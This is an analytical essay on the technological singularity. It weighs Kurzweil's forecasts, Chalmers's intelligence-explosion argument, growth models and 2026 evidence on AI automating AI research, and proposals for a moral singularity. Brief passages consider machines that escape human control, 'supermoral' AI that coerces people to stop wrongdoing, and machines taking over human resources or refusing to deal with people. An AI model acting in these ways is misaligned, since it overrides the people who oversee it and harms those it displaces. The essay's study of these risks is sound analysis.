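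Kurzweil gives separate dates for machines matching human intelligence and for the singularity. In 2005 he expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse as convincingly as a person, by the end of the 2020s. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he put "strong AI" at 2029 and expected machine intelligence to vastly exceed biological intelligence by the mid-2040s. He dates the singularity, when machines would do nearly all of a civilisation's thinking, to 2045. He kept both the 2029 and 2045 dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

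### Objections to the curves

One objection is that the trend in Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart may come from the choice of milestones. The chart plots major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, showing how long ago each event happened and how long the next one took to arrive. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. But people tend to divide recent history more finely than the distant past. Suppose a chronicler picks events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years, which form a perfectly straight line on such a chart, and she would get the same line whether she did this in 1500 or in 2000.

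Kurzweil replied that the trend did not depend on his own choice of events. He combined fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the events into 28 clusters, which showed the same acceleration. This answers the charge that Kurzweil chose events to suit his theory, but the lists' compilers could all have shared a bias towards their own time.

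Kelly made a related point in The Technium, his online book. Whenever one looks at an exponential curve, it seems about to explode "just about now". He also cited the blogger Kevin Drum, who had extended the milestone chart to the present. Kurzweil answered that one cannot validly extend a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis, and that his chart showed only that change had accelerated. He agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effects differ along the way. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, but the network changed the world when it later grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. This is a good reply, although it means that one cannot tell from the shape of the curve alone when the transformation will come. One also has to know what people can do with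 80 million nodes that they could not do with 80,000.

Another common objection is that Kurzweil mistakes S-curves for exponentials, since the two look alike until growth slows. He replied that each paradigm does follow an S-curve, but that a new paradigm takes over and keeps the overall trend exponential. He said this had already happened at least four times in computing.

But a succession of S-curves need not be exponential. Suppose each paradigm multiplies computing power by 1,000. If each lasts twenty years, overall growth is exponential, but if each lasts twice as long as the one before, growth slows down even though a new paradigm always arrives. The forecast therefore depends on how soon and how well each new technology works. Kurzweil accepted part of this in his reply to Kelly, saying that a forecaster has to make sure suitable paradigms are available and will not run out.

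Kurzweil had also answered critics who compared technology to rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food and space. He thought technology's main resources, its accumulated knowledge and the variety of its environment, were "relatively unbounded", and that matter and energy would not limit computing for a century or more. But his equations for double-exponential growth also assume that spending on computers keeps growing, and it can outgrow the economy only until it takes up the whole economy.

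The hardest step in Kurzweil's argument is extending accelerating returns from computing to everything else. In comments on *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, one reader brought up Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much speeding up one part of a task speeds up the whole. If designing a drug takes two years and testing it on patients takes eight, instant design cuts the total only from ten years to eight. Another reader complained that Kurzweil measured exponential growth in solar power by the amount installed rather than by watts per dollar. The amount installed can rise because buyers spend more, even if the technology doesn't improve.

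Kurzweil answered that other fields speed up once they become information technologies. His favourite example was the human genome project. Critics had calculated that it would take thousands of years at the early pace, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. John Smart, another writer who responded to him in *The Futurist*, still thought him too optimistic, and doubted in *Technology and Human Enhancement* (2006) that biotechnology could make substantially better biological humans.

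Cheaper computing has not brought comparable acceleration in longevity or economic output, and two forecasts Kurzweil made about them in 2001 were wrong. He predicted that within ten years life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year, and that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. From the 3.5 per cent a year that he took as the official limit, two doublings would have brought American growth to 14 per cent by about 2020, but it has averaged little more than 2 per cent since 2000. He had warned that official statistics understate improvements in quality, but the estimated shortfall he cited was only about one percentage point a year.

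### Does evolution move towards love?

Near the end of the 2001 essay, Kurzweil gave the law a moral meaning. He wrote that evolution moves towards greater complexity, elegance, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and "subtle attributes such as love". Believers say that God has these qualities without limit, and Kurzweil thought that evolution moves towards that state without ever reaching it. He saw evolving as the purpose of life and the singularity as the goal of civilisation. He stressed that these remarks were about the end result and that his forecast did not rest on them. But the moral claim could still be true if it followed from the forecast.

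The equations cannot support it, because their variables stand for computing power, spending and technical knowledge. Kurzweil's claim that evolution increases "order" is a more promising candidate. In an essay he reissued in the anniversary collection *celebrating* (2020), he defined order as information that fits a purpose. For a living thing the purpose is survival, and for a program that evolves investment strategies it is making money. Order in this sense measures how well the means suit the end, whatever the end is. A virus gains order when it gets better at evading a vaccine, and a secret police force gains order when it keeps more accurate files.

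Kurzweil offered better support for the claim about intelligence. Whenever his company made its speech-recognition software slightly more intelligent, sales rose, and some rivals that fell behind went out of business. Such competition gives firms a reason to make machines more intelligent. It may also give them a reason to make beautiful things, since people pay for beauty, but people also pay for cigarettes and weapons. And nobody profits from a parent's love for a child the way a software company profits from a better product.

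In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil suggested a link between love and computing. He wrote that machines can join together, become one and separate again, and that humans call this "falling in love", though they do it only briefly and unreliably. Faster connections would bring more love if love were only the merging of minds, but loving someone also means caring about what happens to them, and two computers could share all their data without caring about anything.

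The same chapter ends with an imaginary conversation in which George, a machine from 2048, promises to treat biological humans with "reverence". Kurzweil, in his own voice, points out that keeping them would take few resources, since the whole biosphere makes up less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. He compares this with the way people try to preserve the rain forest. Molly, a human from 2004, answers that this was what she was afraid of, because so little of the rain forest is left. As her reply shows, humans' small use of resources gives machines less reason to get rid of them but doesn't give machines a reason to look after them.

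Elsewhere Kurzweil did not treat a good outcome as guaranteed. He wrote that the singularity would also amplify people's power to act on their destructive inclinations, and he supported a ban on machines that could copy themselves in the wild. At a conference on the singularity, as The New Atlantis (2009) reported, he said that the best way to give future AI systems the values people want was for people to have those values now. This advice would be largely unnecessary if technological evolution produced good values by itself. Kurzweil presented his own standard as the direction of evolution, whereas the philosopher Max More was more open about where his came from. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More hoped that people would progress to something better than human "according to my values", a standard that someone with different values can dispute.

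Richard Eckersley, who had surveyed young people about their hopes for the future, challenged Kurzweil in *The Futurist* in 2006. *Techno-Utopia and Human Values* (2006) reported that only a fifth to a quarter of them believed in the kind of technical fixes Kurzweil championed, and that about three-quarters thought science and technology were alienating people from one another and from nature. Eckersley noted in a follow-up that almost 70 per cent still said science and technology offered the best hope of meeting the challenges ahead, but that the young people expected the powerful to use new inventions to entrench their position. His main objection was that health and happiness come from close relationships, belonging and meaning, which he thought had almost no connection to the future Kurzweil described.

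Kurzweil (2006), in *Ray Kurzweil Responds to Richard Eckersley*, called this a romantic view of the past. Two centuries ago, he wrote, a single infection could plunge a family into desperation, and life expectancy was in the thirties "even ignoring infant mortality". He was wrong to exclude infant mortality, because historical averages that low include the many children who died young, but those deaths are still a strong argument for modern medicine. He also replied that the telephone and the internet serve the need for connection that Eckersley valued. These examples show that technology has often helped people get what they care about, but not that it evolves towards what is good.

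Kurzweil's article ended with the prediction that progress would continue "until the entire universe is at our fingertips". Eckersley took this to be a claim about destiny, and he also asked who or what had ordained it. He argued that biological evolution had not set this course and that people had never decided on it. Kurzweil's reply did not answer the question. In 2001 he had argued that economic competition would make the process almost impossible to stop, but the same would be true of an arms race.

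## Whether the case for a technological singularity holds

Vinge and Kurzweil described the singularity so differently that an objection to one account may not apply to the other. Eden spent almost a decade studying such accounts and concluded that the careful ones share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is growth at a rising rate, although authors disagree about what grows. Kurzweil chose the computing power that a dollar buys, Hanson chose the economy, and Good chose intelligence. Eden defines discontinuity as a turning point in human history that people cannot see past. Superintelligence is intelligence so far above the human range that IQ tests cannot measure it.

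An author can accept some of these elements and reject others. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who measures evolution by "energy rate density", the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. Chaisson uses it to trace an accelerating trend through galaxies, living things and machines, and he expects superintelligence to come next. But he rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale superintelligence would matter no more than earlier steps in the trend. His conclusion depends on that scale, since an event that is routine in the history of galaxies can still end human affairs as people know them, and von Neumann's remark was only about human affairs.

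Vinge chose differently. He insisted on superintelligence but, when Hanson pressed him, left open how fast the change would be. The philosopher David Chalmers also put superintelligence first and tried to show that it would follow from assumptions most people already accept.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument as three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
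2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which he defined as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument would hold even if Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates were badly wrong. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately kept this definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the argument would show only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it.

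Chalmers gave two arguments for expecting human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He admitted that evolution may have needed enormous luck, but he thought the argument held up reasonably well. He measured intelligence entirely by behaviour, which let him set aside whether such a machine would be conscious.

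He relied on an "extendible" method to get from human-level AI to something better, meaning a method that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be either, since a more accurate simulation of an average brain would still have average intelligence. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

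In 2010 Chalmers thought nobody was close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. Since then, most progress has come from machine learning, and developers have repeatedly made systems more capable by using more data, more computing power and better algorithms. This supports his view that people will reach human-level AI by a method they can extend, but it gives much less support to the final step, to superintelligence.

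### The proportionality thesis

For that step, Chalmers used Good's chain of machines that design better machines. The chain continues only if each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this assumption the "proportionality thesis" and thought it was the most promising place to attack his argument.

The outcome depends heavily on whether the gains in intelligence shrink from one generation to the next. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, as in an example from Chalmers, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than those people.

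For Chalmers's argument, it would be enough for the thesis to hold for one kind of AI system over perhaps a hundred generations. The argument doesn't require infinite growth either, although he described a "speed explosion" in which growth would become infinite. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and that the designers are AI systems running on those computers. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total, which meets Ord's condition for a singularity. Chalmers agreed that the laws of physics would stop the process before it reached infinity, but he thought they might allow it to go far beyond human ability first. He also pointed out that faster hardware could produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion even if gains in intelligence tailed off, though Vinge's example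 of a sped-up dog suggests that it would not produce all of them.

Chalmers offered little direct evidence for proportionality. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gave two reasons why this example proves little. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is not evidence about the hundredth generation. Intelligence is also different from design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design computers.

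Chalmers partly answered the second point by showing that the argument works without a general notion of intelligence, as long as some ability makes its possessors better at creating systems that have more of it. His main candidate is programming, since good programmers can write programs that program. But this version still assumes that the returns are sustained over many generations, and Turing's example cannot show that they are.

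### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad expects the returns to fall. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it: the careless fish near the surface go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval in America for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they won approval for less than one. In computing, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry sustained Moore's law only by putting in about eighteen times as much effort. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

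One reply is that runaway growth is possible even if all of this is true. A commenter on Riley Harris's Effective Altruism Forum summary of Thorstad's paper pointed out that standard models of economic growth also assume that ideas get harder to find. These models still predict growth that reaches infinity in finite time if AI can do most useful work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers.

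A model by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI, helps to explain how both things can be true. In one common form it reads

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same ability. R is research effort. λ measures how much discovery speeds up with extra effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The proportional growth rate of A is R^λ/A^β. If β is above zero and research effort stays the same, growth slows as algorithms improve, as Thorstad says.

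Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Algorithms that are twice as efficient allow twice as many AI researchers to run, so R rises in step with A. With R equal to A, the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1 + λ − β)

This equation has a finite-time singularity whenever its exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. A runaway therefore requires the return to research effort, λ/β, to be greater than 1, so each doubling of research effort must more than double efficiency in the long run. Ideas can keep getting harder to find, provided that the supply of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

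Historical data allow a rough test of whether returns are that high. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the usual method is to check whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the inputs to research. The same test works on Bloom's figures for chips. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold (21.5 doublings) between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold (just over four doublings), so the number of transistors doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. The fall in productivity that Thorstad cites is compatible with returns far above the level needed for a runaway.

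This weakens one of Thorstad's criticisms of Bostrom, who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom modelled the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each extra unit of intelligence. He suggested that Moore's law had continued under roughly constant effort, so recalcitrance must have fallen as computers improved. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and goes to infinity after 18 months. Thorstad is right that effort was not constant. But if transistors are the measure, effort rose eighteen-fold while output rose three-million-fold, and the effort needed for each *extra* transistor still fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

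A better objection is that transistors may be a bad measure of intelligence. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence had kept pace with transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and few people would accept that they did. He also cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The chess and Go results are less damaging to the case for a singularity than they sound, because Thompson's team used Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds.

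The returns may also be lower for AI researchers than for the human researchers in the historical data. Epoch AI's title refers to limits on how far researchers can work in parallel. A thousand copies of a scientist cannot finish a month-long experiment in 43 minutes if each stage depends on the result of the one before. In Jones's equation, such limits lower λ, which lowers the return.

Other feedback loops could make up for a return below 1. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two. Progress in one field of research can help another, and higher economic output can pay for more research. They found that growth becomes explosive if these loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In one simulation that assumed full automation of software research, automating 5 per cent of research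 in other sectors was enough to produce a singularity within six years. In a review of similar models, Trammell and Korinek concluded that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself. Automating production, so that machines could build more machines, raised growth dramatically in a much wider range of cases.

Thorstad thinks that a sustained period of exponential or faster growth in machine intelligence would be extraordinary, so those who predict one need extraordinary evidence. He can make this case without proving that returns are too low, and his objections succeed in making it. The growth models show that runaway growth is possible even if ideas get harder to find, but anyone who predicts it still has to show that returns are high enough and would stay high.

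### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Even high returns would help little if one essential part of the process could not speed up. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's work became instant, the whole algorithm would run only ten times faster. One of Kurzweil's readers made the same point about drug testing.

Cunningham and colleagues show how such a bottleneck could turn a runaway into a "growth spurt". Suppose that an AI system depends on two algorithms, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and that their computing costs add up:

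1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both algorithms start with an efficiency of 1, overall efficiency is 0.5. If AI systems then make the second algorithm a thousand times more efficient but cannot improve the first, overall efficiency rises to 0.999. Observers would see rapid progress that seemed self-reinforcing, but it would stop just before overall efficiency doubled. Some algorithms also have natural limits. For example, code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as efficient.

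Commenters on Harris's summary argued that developers can usually get round a bottleneck. If they run short of data, they can look for algorithms that need less or use computing power to produce more. One commenter added that bottlenecks had not stopped people from building AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any human. AlphaZero is a good example for tasks that a computer can practise by itself, because it learned by playing millions of games against itself and the result of each game was clear immediately. But a system that designs drugs or power stations has to wait for results from the physical world.

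AI research falls somewhere in between. Its results are produced on computers, but many require expensive experiments. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of its models. If experiments are as essential as researchers, a million AI researchers without extra computers might achieve little. There is also evidence that many of the best new algorithms help mainly when developers train very large models. In the extreme case, better algorithms improve AI only as long as computing power keeps growing.

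*Lossy self-improvement*, from the machine-learning newsletter Interconnects, predicts many smaller losses instead of one decisive bottleneck. Developers would get more repetition and waste as they applied more agents and computing power to a problem. Models would become central to their own development, but progress would be closer to linear than exponential.

Physical limits are more certain than any of these bottlenecks. Some transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, and chips overheat if too much energy passes through them. Thorstad also cites a 1960 model in which the world's population grew hyperbolically and reached infinity in 2026. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth then slowed, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

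However, a limit defeats Chalmers's conclusion only if it lies below superintelligence. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought human beings close to the highest intelligence that physics allows, and the size of an atom does not show that he was wrong. Limits on energy and materials could still slow the last stage of progress, which Chalmers allows for by treating resource shortages as defeaters.

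That makes the argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition helped to cancel at least twenty American data-centre projects. If enough cancellations stopped AI progress, Chalmers's premises could all be true and superintelligence would still not arrive. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people might decide not to build such machines or the machines might decide not to build successors. When he discussed a government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that America would not impose one, for fear that a foreign power would build the machines first.

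### How strong the feedback was in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing some of the research on AI, so researchers no longer had to rely on chips and drugs to estimate returns. In a research note, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, pointed out that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while others mean only research that needs no humans, or growth faster than exponential. Cunningham wrote the note with Parker Whitfill. In their longer paper with other co-authors, they avoid the term and ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if developers added no more people or computers.

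The case for a technological singularity depends on how much research effort improves algorithms, how much those algorithms improve AI, and how much the improved AI adds to research effort. Each effect is measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, the acceleration in AI progress sustains itself.

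Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research effort at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling every year. They measured AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. They estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To keep the loop going, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

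The evidence on how much AI raises productivity is weak. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the American developer Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential trial found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded, well below the 15 per cent threshold, which would have produced a more than ninefold gain.

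Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Respondents to METR's own survey of technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would mean only about 4 per cent per point. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold speed-up in progress that it can attribute to AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict what its engineers report, since people can finish their own tasks much faster and still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

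The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who thinks algorithms have become ten times more efficient each year, not three. If he is right and the other figures stay the same, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The fourfold gain engineers reported would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain would not. METR's note describes the calculation as a very loose first draft. The calculation suggests that the loop was too weak in mid-2026, but it doesn't rule out the opposite.

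There is better evidence that the loop was getting stronger. Anthropic compared the choices that its models and human researchers made at decision points in AI research. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduced a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. He guessed that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that OpenAI expected the agents to be worth the money, but not how much faster the research went.

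Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. In a 2025 study, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines computers and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Skilled general forecasters gave it 8 per cent. Clark could be right about automation even if this acceleration never came. In Jones's equation, even fully automated research slows down if the return is below 1, whereas I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

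The pace of progress alone would not be enough to tell whether a runaway had begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the reproduction number of a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger effects in later rounds of development, and below 1 the effects fade. A self-amplifying process could start before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases. Progress can also be very fast with a number below 1 if developers keep adding people and computers.

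### A jump on one test and a steady rise on another

AI progress in 2026 looked like a sudden jump on one measure and a steady trend on another. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March. By early September it was 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up, which is used for like-for-like comparisons. Over the same months, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about its earlier rate of roughly 15 points a year.

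Both could be right, because steady progress can produce a sudden jump in scores on a test with a fixed level of difficulty. Suppose a system's ability rises from zero by one unit every month and its score follows an S-curve, reaching 50 per cent at an ability of 5. It scores less than 1 per cent at the start, 27 per cent after four months, 73 per cent after six and 99 per cent after ten. The score rises fastest around the fifth month, even though ability grows at the same rate throughout. This example does not prove that ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped for the same reason. Developers may also have made a real breakthrough in the skills it tests, which a broad index could hide by averaging it with slower progress elsewhere.

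Changing the scale can also create or remove an acceleration. Chalmers conceded that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some other measure, such as a logarithmic one. Cunningham and colleagues defined capability in their equations as the exponential of the Epoch index, so an ordinary year's gain of 15 points multiplies capability more than three-million-fold, although the index itself rises in a straight line. Their test for a runaway avoids the problem because it depends on how much extra research the improved AI makes possible. A different scale for capability would change two of the three elasticities in opposite directions and leave their product the same.

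Runaway progress in AI research might not extend to other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. They think an acceleration is more likely in the narrow abilities, at least in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct. Mathematics and software could see a burst of results while messier work changed little. But a narrow system might discover a way of learning that carried over to everything else.

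Chalmers had anticipated this gap. Most abilities people care about, such as doing science or making peace, do not improve themselves, so they would grow explosively only if they increased along with an ability that does. He found this more plausible for science than for happiness, and he thought that some measures of intelligence might have little connection with wisdom. But a machine that lacked one of these qualities might still be able to create other machines that had it, though whether it did so would depend on its goals.

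## What a moral or ethical singularity has been taken to mean

Neither "moral singularity" nor "ethical singularity" has a settled meaning, and few people have written about either. Some writers describe such an event but call it something else. The literature contains at least five different ideas, which have little in common except a connection with AI.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell linked singularities with morality in an 1873 essay that Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes. He described singular points, at which a tiny cause can have enormous effects and prediction fails. He thought that people reach such points when they stand on "a physical or moral watershed". If someone is hesitating over whether to report a crime, for example, a passing remark might tip her decision, and the choice might shape the rest of her life. But Maxwell's watersheds happen all the time, and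 they have nothing to do with accelerating progress or superhuman minds.

### Machines with better morals than people

In a March 2015 blog post, *The Supermoral Singularity*, Nell Watson predicted a "machine-driven moral singularity" in the near future. She meant a runaway process in which machines keep revising their own moral rules until their morality is objectively better than that of humans. She calls such machines "supermoral" and thinks they could appear surprisingly early, perhaps before machines have general intelligence. She also considers them more dangerous than machines with no morals, because they might go to great lengths to stop people from doing wrong. Watson (2019) expanded the post into an article for the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. Four anonymous reviewers assessed the article, but its argument is speculative, and no experiment or formal model supports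 it.

The word "objectively" commits her to something like moral realism. An anti-realist could accept a weaker version, in which the machines' rules only become more consistent. But more consistent rules are not necessarily better, since a machine could resolve a conflict between mercy and punishment by giving up mercy.

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall gave a more hopeful version, which he called "hyperhuman morality". He expected machines to become morally better than people and then to teach them, as an "insightful mentor". He pointed out that people lived in small warring tribes forty thousand years ago and now live mostly at peace in societies that span continents, although their genes have hardly changed. He concluded that better ideas had made people better. He added that machines would consist entirely of human ideas, and their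 builders could choose the best ones.

Hall listed other advantages machines might have. They could inherit the memories of earlier machines, so they would not have to learn every moral lesson again. They could open their programs to inspection, so others could check that they meant to keep their promises. A machine that expected to live forever would also have more reason to avoid committing a crime, because it would have to hide it forever.

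These are mostly reasons to behave well towards others who can reward or punish. Hall admitted that differences in ability might be much greater among machines than among people, which could remove the pressure to return favours. He hoped that trade would still connect machines with humans. In his example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets an hour or four of the more complicated "doohickeys", while her neighbour Joe can make only one of either. Trading Joe twelve widgets for eight doohickeys saves her half an hour and him four hours. But if she could gain more than half an hour's output by taking over Joe's workshop, trade would give her no reason to leave it to him.

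Hall doubted any of this would happen suddenly. He expected about a decade between the first general, self-improving AI systems and systems significantly more capable than people. He thought early human-level systems would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, which was a poor guess given how much AI companies were spending on AI coding by 2026. He believed moral machines would "only accelerate something we've been doing for a long time". But he also thought machines might refuse to deal with people if people turned out to be the most selfish and least honest of all thinking creatures, and that people would deserve it.

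### Moral reasoning that people cannot follow

John Fly's *The Ethical Event Horizon* (2025) borrows its metaphor from cosmology, where nobody can observe events beyond an event horizon. Fly defines an ethical event horizon as a boundary past which a mind of a given intelligence cannot comprehend ethical implications. In his account, humans have such a horizon, and a superintelligence's would be much farther away.

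Fly explains the difference in terms of causes and effects. People usually notice only "shallow" ones, which are immediate or obvious, whereas a superintelligence could trace "deep" ones through many systems and over generations. He illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People see a single moment and two possible outcomes, but Fly's superintelligence would also see the maintenance schedules and budget decisions behind the accident, the events that brought each worker to the tracks, and how either choice would later change institutions and public attitudes.

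He attributes the human horizon mainly to working memory, which can handle only about four items at once. He suggests that moral norms are a form of compression, and that people follow a rule such as "do not lie" because they cannot work out every case from scratch. His evidence includes a study in which demands on working memory cut the share of utilitarian decisions, which favour the greater number, from about 93 to 70 per cent under time pressure. This suggests that people choose differently when their memory is overloaded, but it doesn't show that they choose worse unless the utilitarian answer was the right one. It also doesn't locate a boundary past which understanding fails.

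Fly describes these boundaries as measurable in his abstract but later concedes that measuring them directly is a problem, because researchers would have to identify considerations that no human can comprehend. People also reason with the help of paper, computers and one another. A team of engineers can understand how an airliner works even if no member can hold the whole design in her head. Fly accepts that cooperation moves the horizon but denies that cooperation removes it. He is probably right that some limit remains, but there may be nothing of moral importance beyond it. He takes no position on whether a superintelligence would have better ethical judgement or only more information.

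Fly also interprets the long dispute over abortion as a sign of limited minds. He grants that incompatible values play a part, but thinks people may not properly understand what the conflict is about. The two sides may instead understand each other well enough and value different things. If so, a greater intelligence could explain the dispute perfectly without being able to settle it.

As in Finney's insect example, prediction does not always require understanding. Judges might learn from experience that a machine always recommends shorter prison sentences, without knowing why. Fly's horizon is similar to Vinge's claim that people cannot model superhuman minds, but the horizon does not necessarily make the future unpredictable.

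John David Kaweske's short blog post *The Ethical Singularity* (2025) used that name for almost the same idea, defining it as the moment when AI can reason about ethics in ways that exceed human "comprehension or control". But comprehension and control are different, since people can switch off a machine they do not understand and may fail to stop a burglar whose motives are clear. Fly is more careful and treats the inability to understand a superintelligence and the inability to resist it as separate problems.

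### Who counts morally, and what people value

AI Magazine (2026) listed seven "singularities" in its January interview with Daniel Hulme, chief AI officer of the advertising group WPP. The technological singularity is the creation of intelligence a million times more powerful than humans. The social one occurs when humanity cures death, and the political one when people no longer know what is true. The ethical singularity occurs when machines "gain consciousness and deserve moral consideration".

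The ethical singularity seems to be a late addition to Hulme's list. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Six Singularities (There’s Not Just One)* (2024) gives only six, based on PESTLE, a checklist that companies use to assess political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental change. The list of seven follows STEEPLE, a version that adds ethics, so Hulme may have added the ethical singularity to match it. He has since presented all seven in a keynote that Acquia's *Event Highlights* (2026) summarises.

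A magazine interview is a weak source for a philosophical definition. Hulme also has a commercial interest in the subject, since he founded Conscium, a company that works on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. According to AI Magazine, he thinks a conscious superintelligence might be safer than a "zombie" one, because a machine that understood suffering might show more restraint.

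Hulme's definition concerns moral patients, beings that others can wrong, whereas the other proposals about machines concern moral agents, beings that can do right or wrong. He also treats becoming conscious and coming to deserve moral consideration as a single event, although one might happen without the other. A machine might be conscious of colours but unable to suffer or want anything, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone could wrong such a machine.

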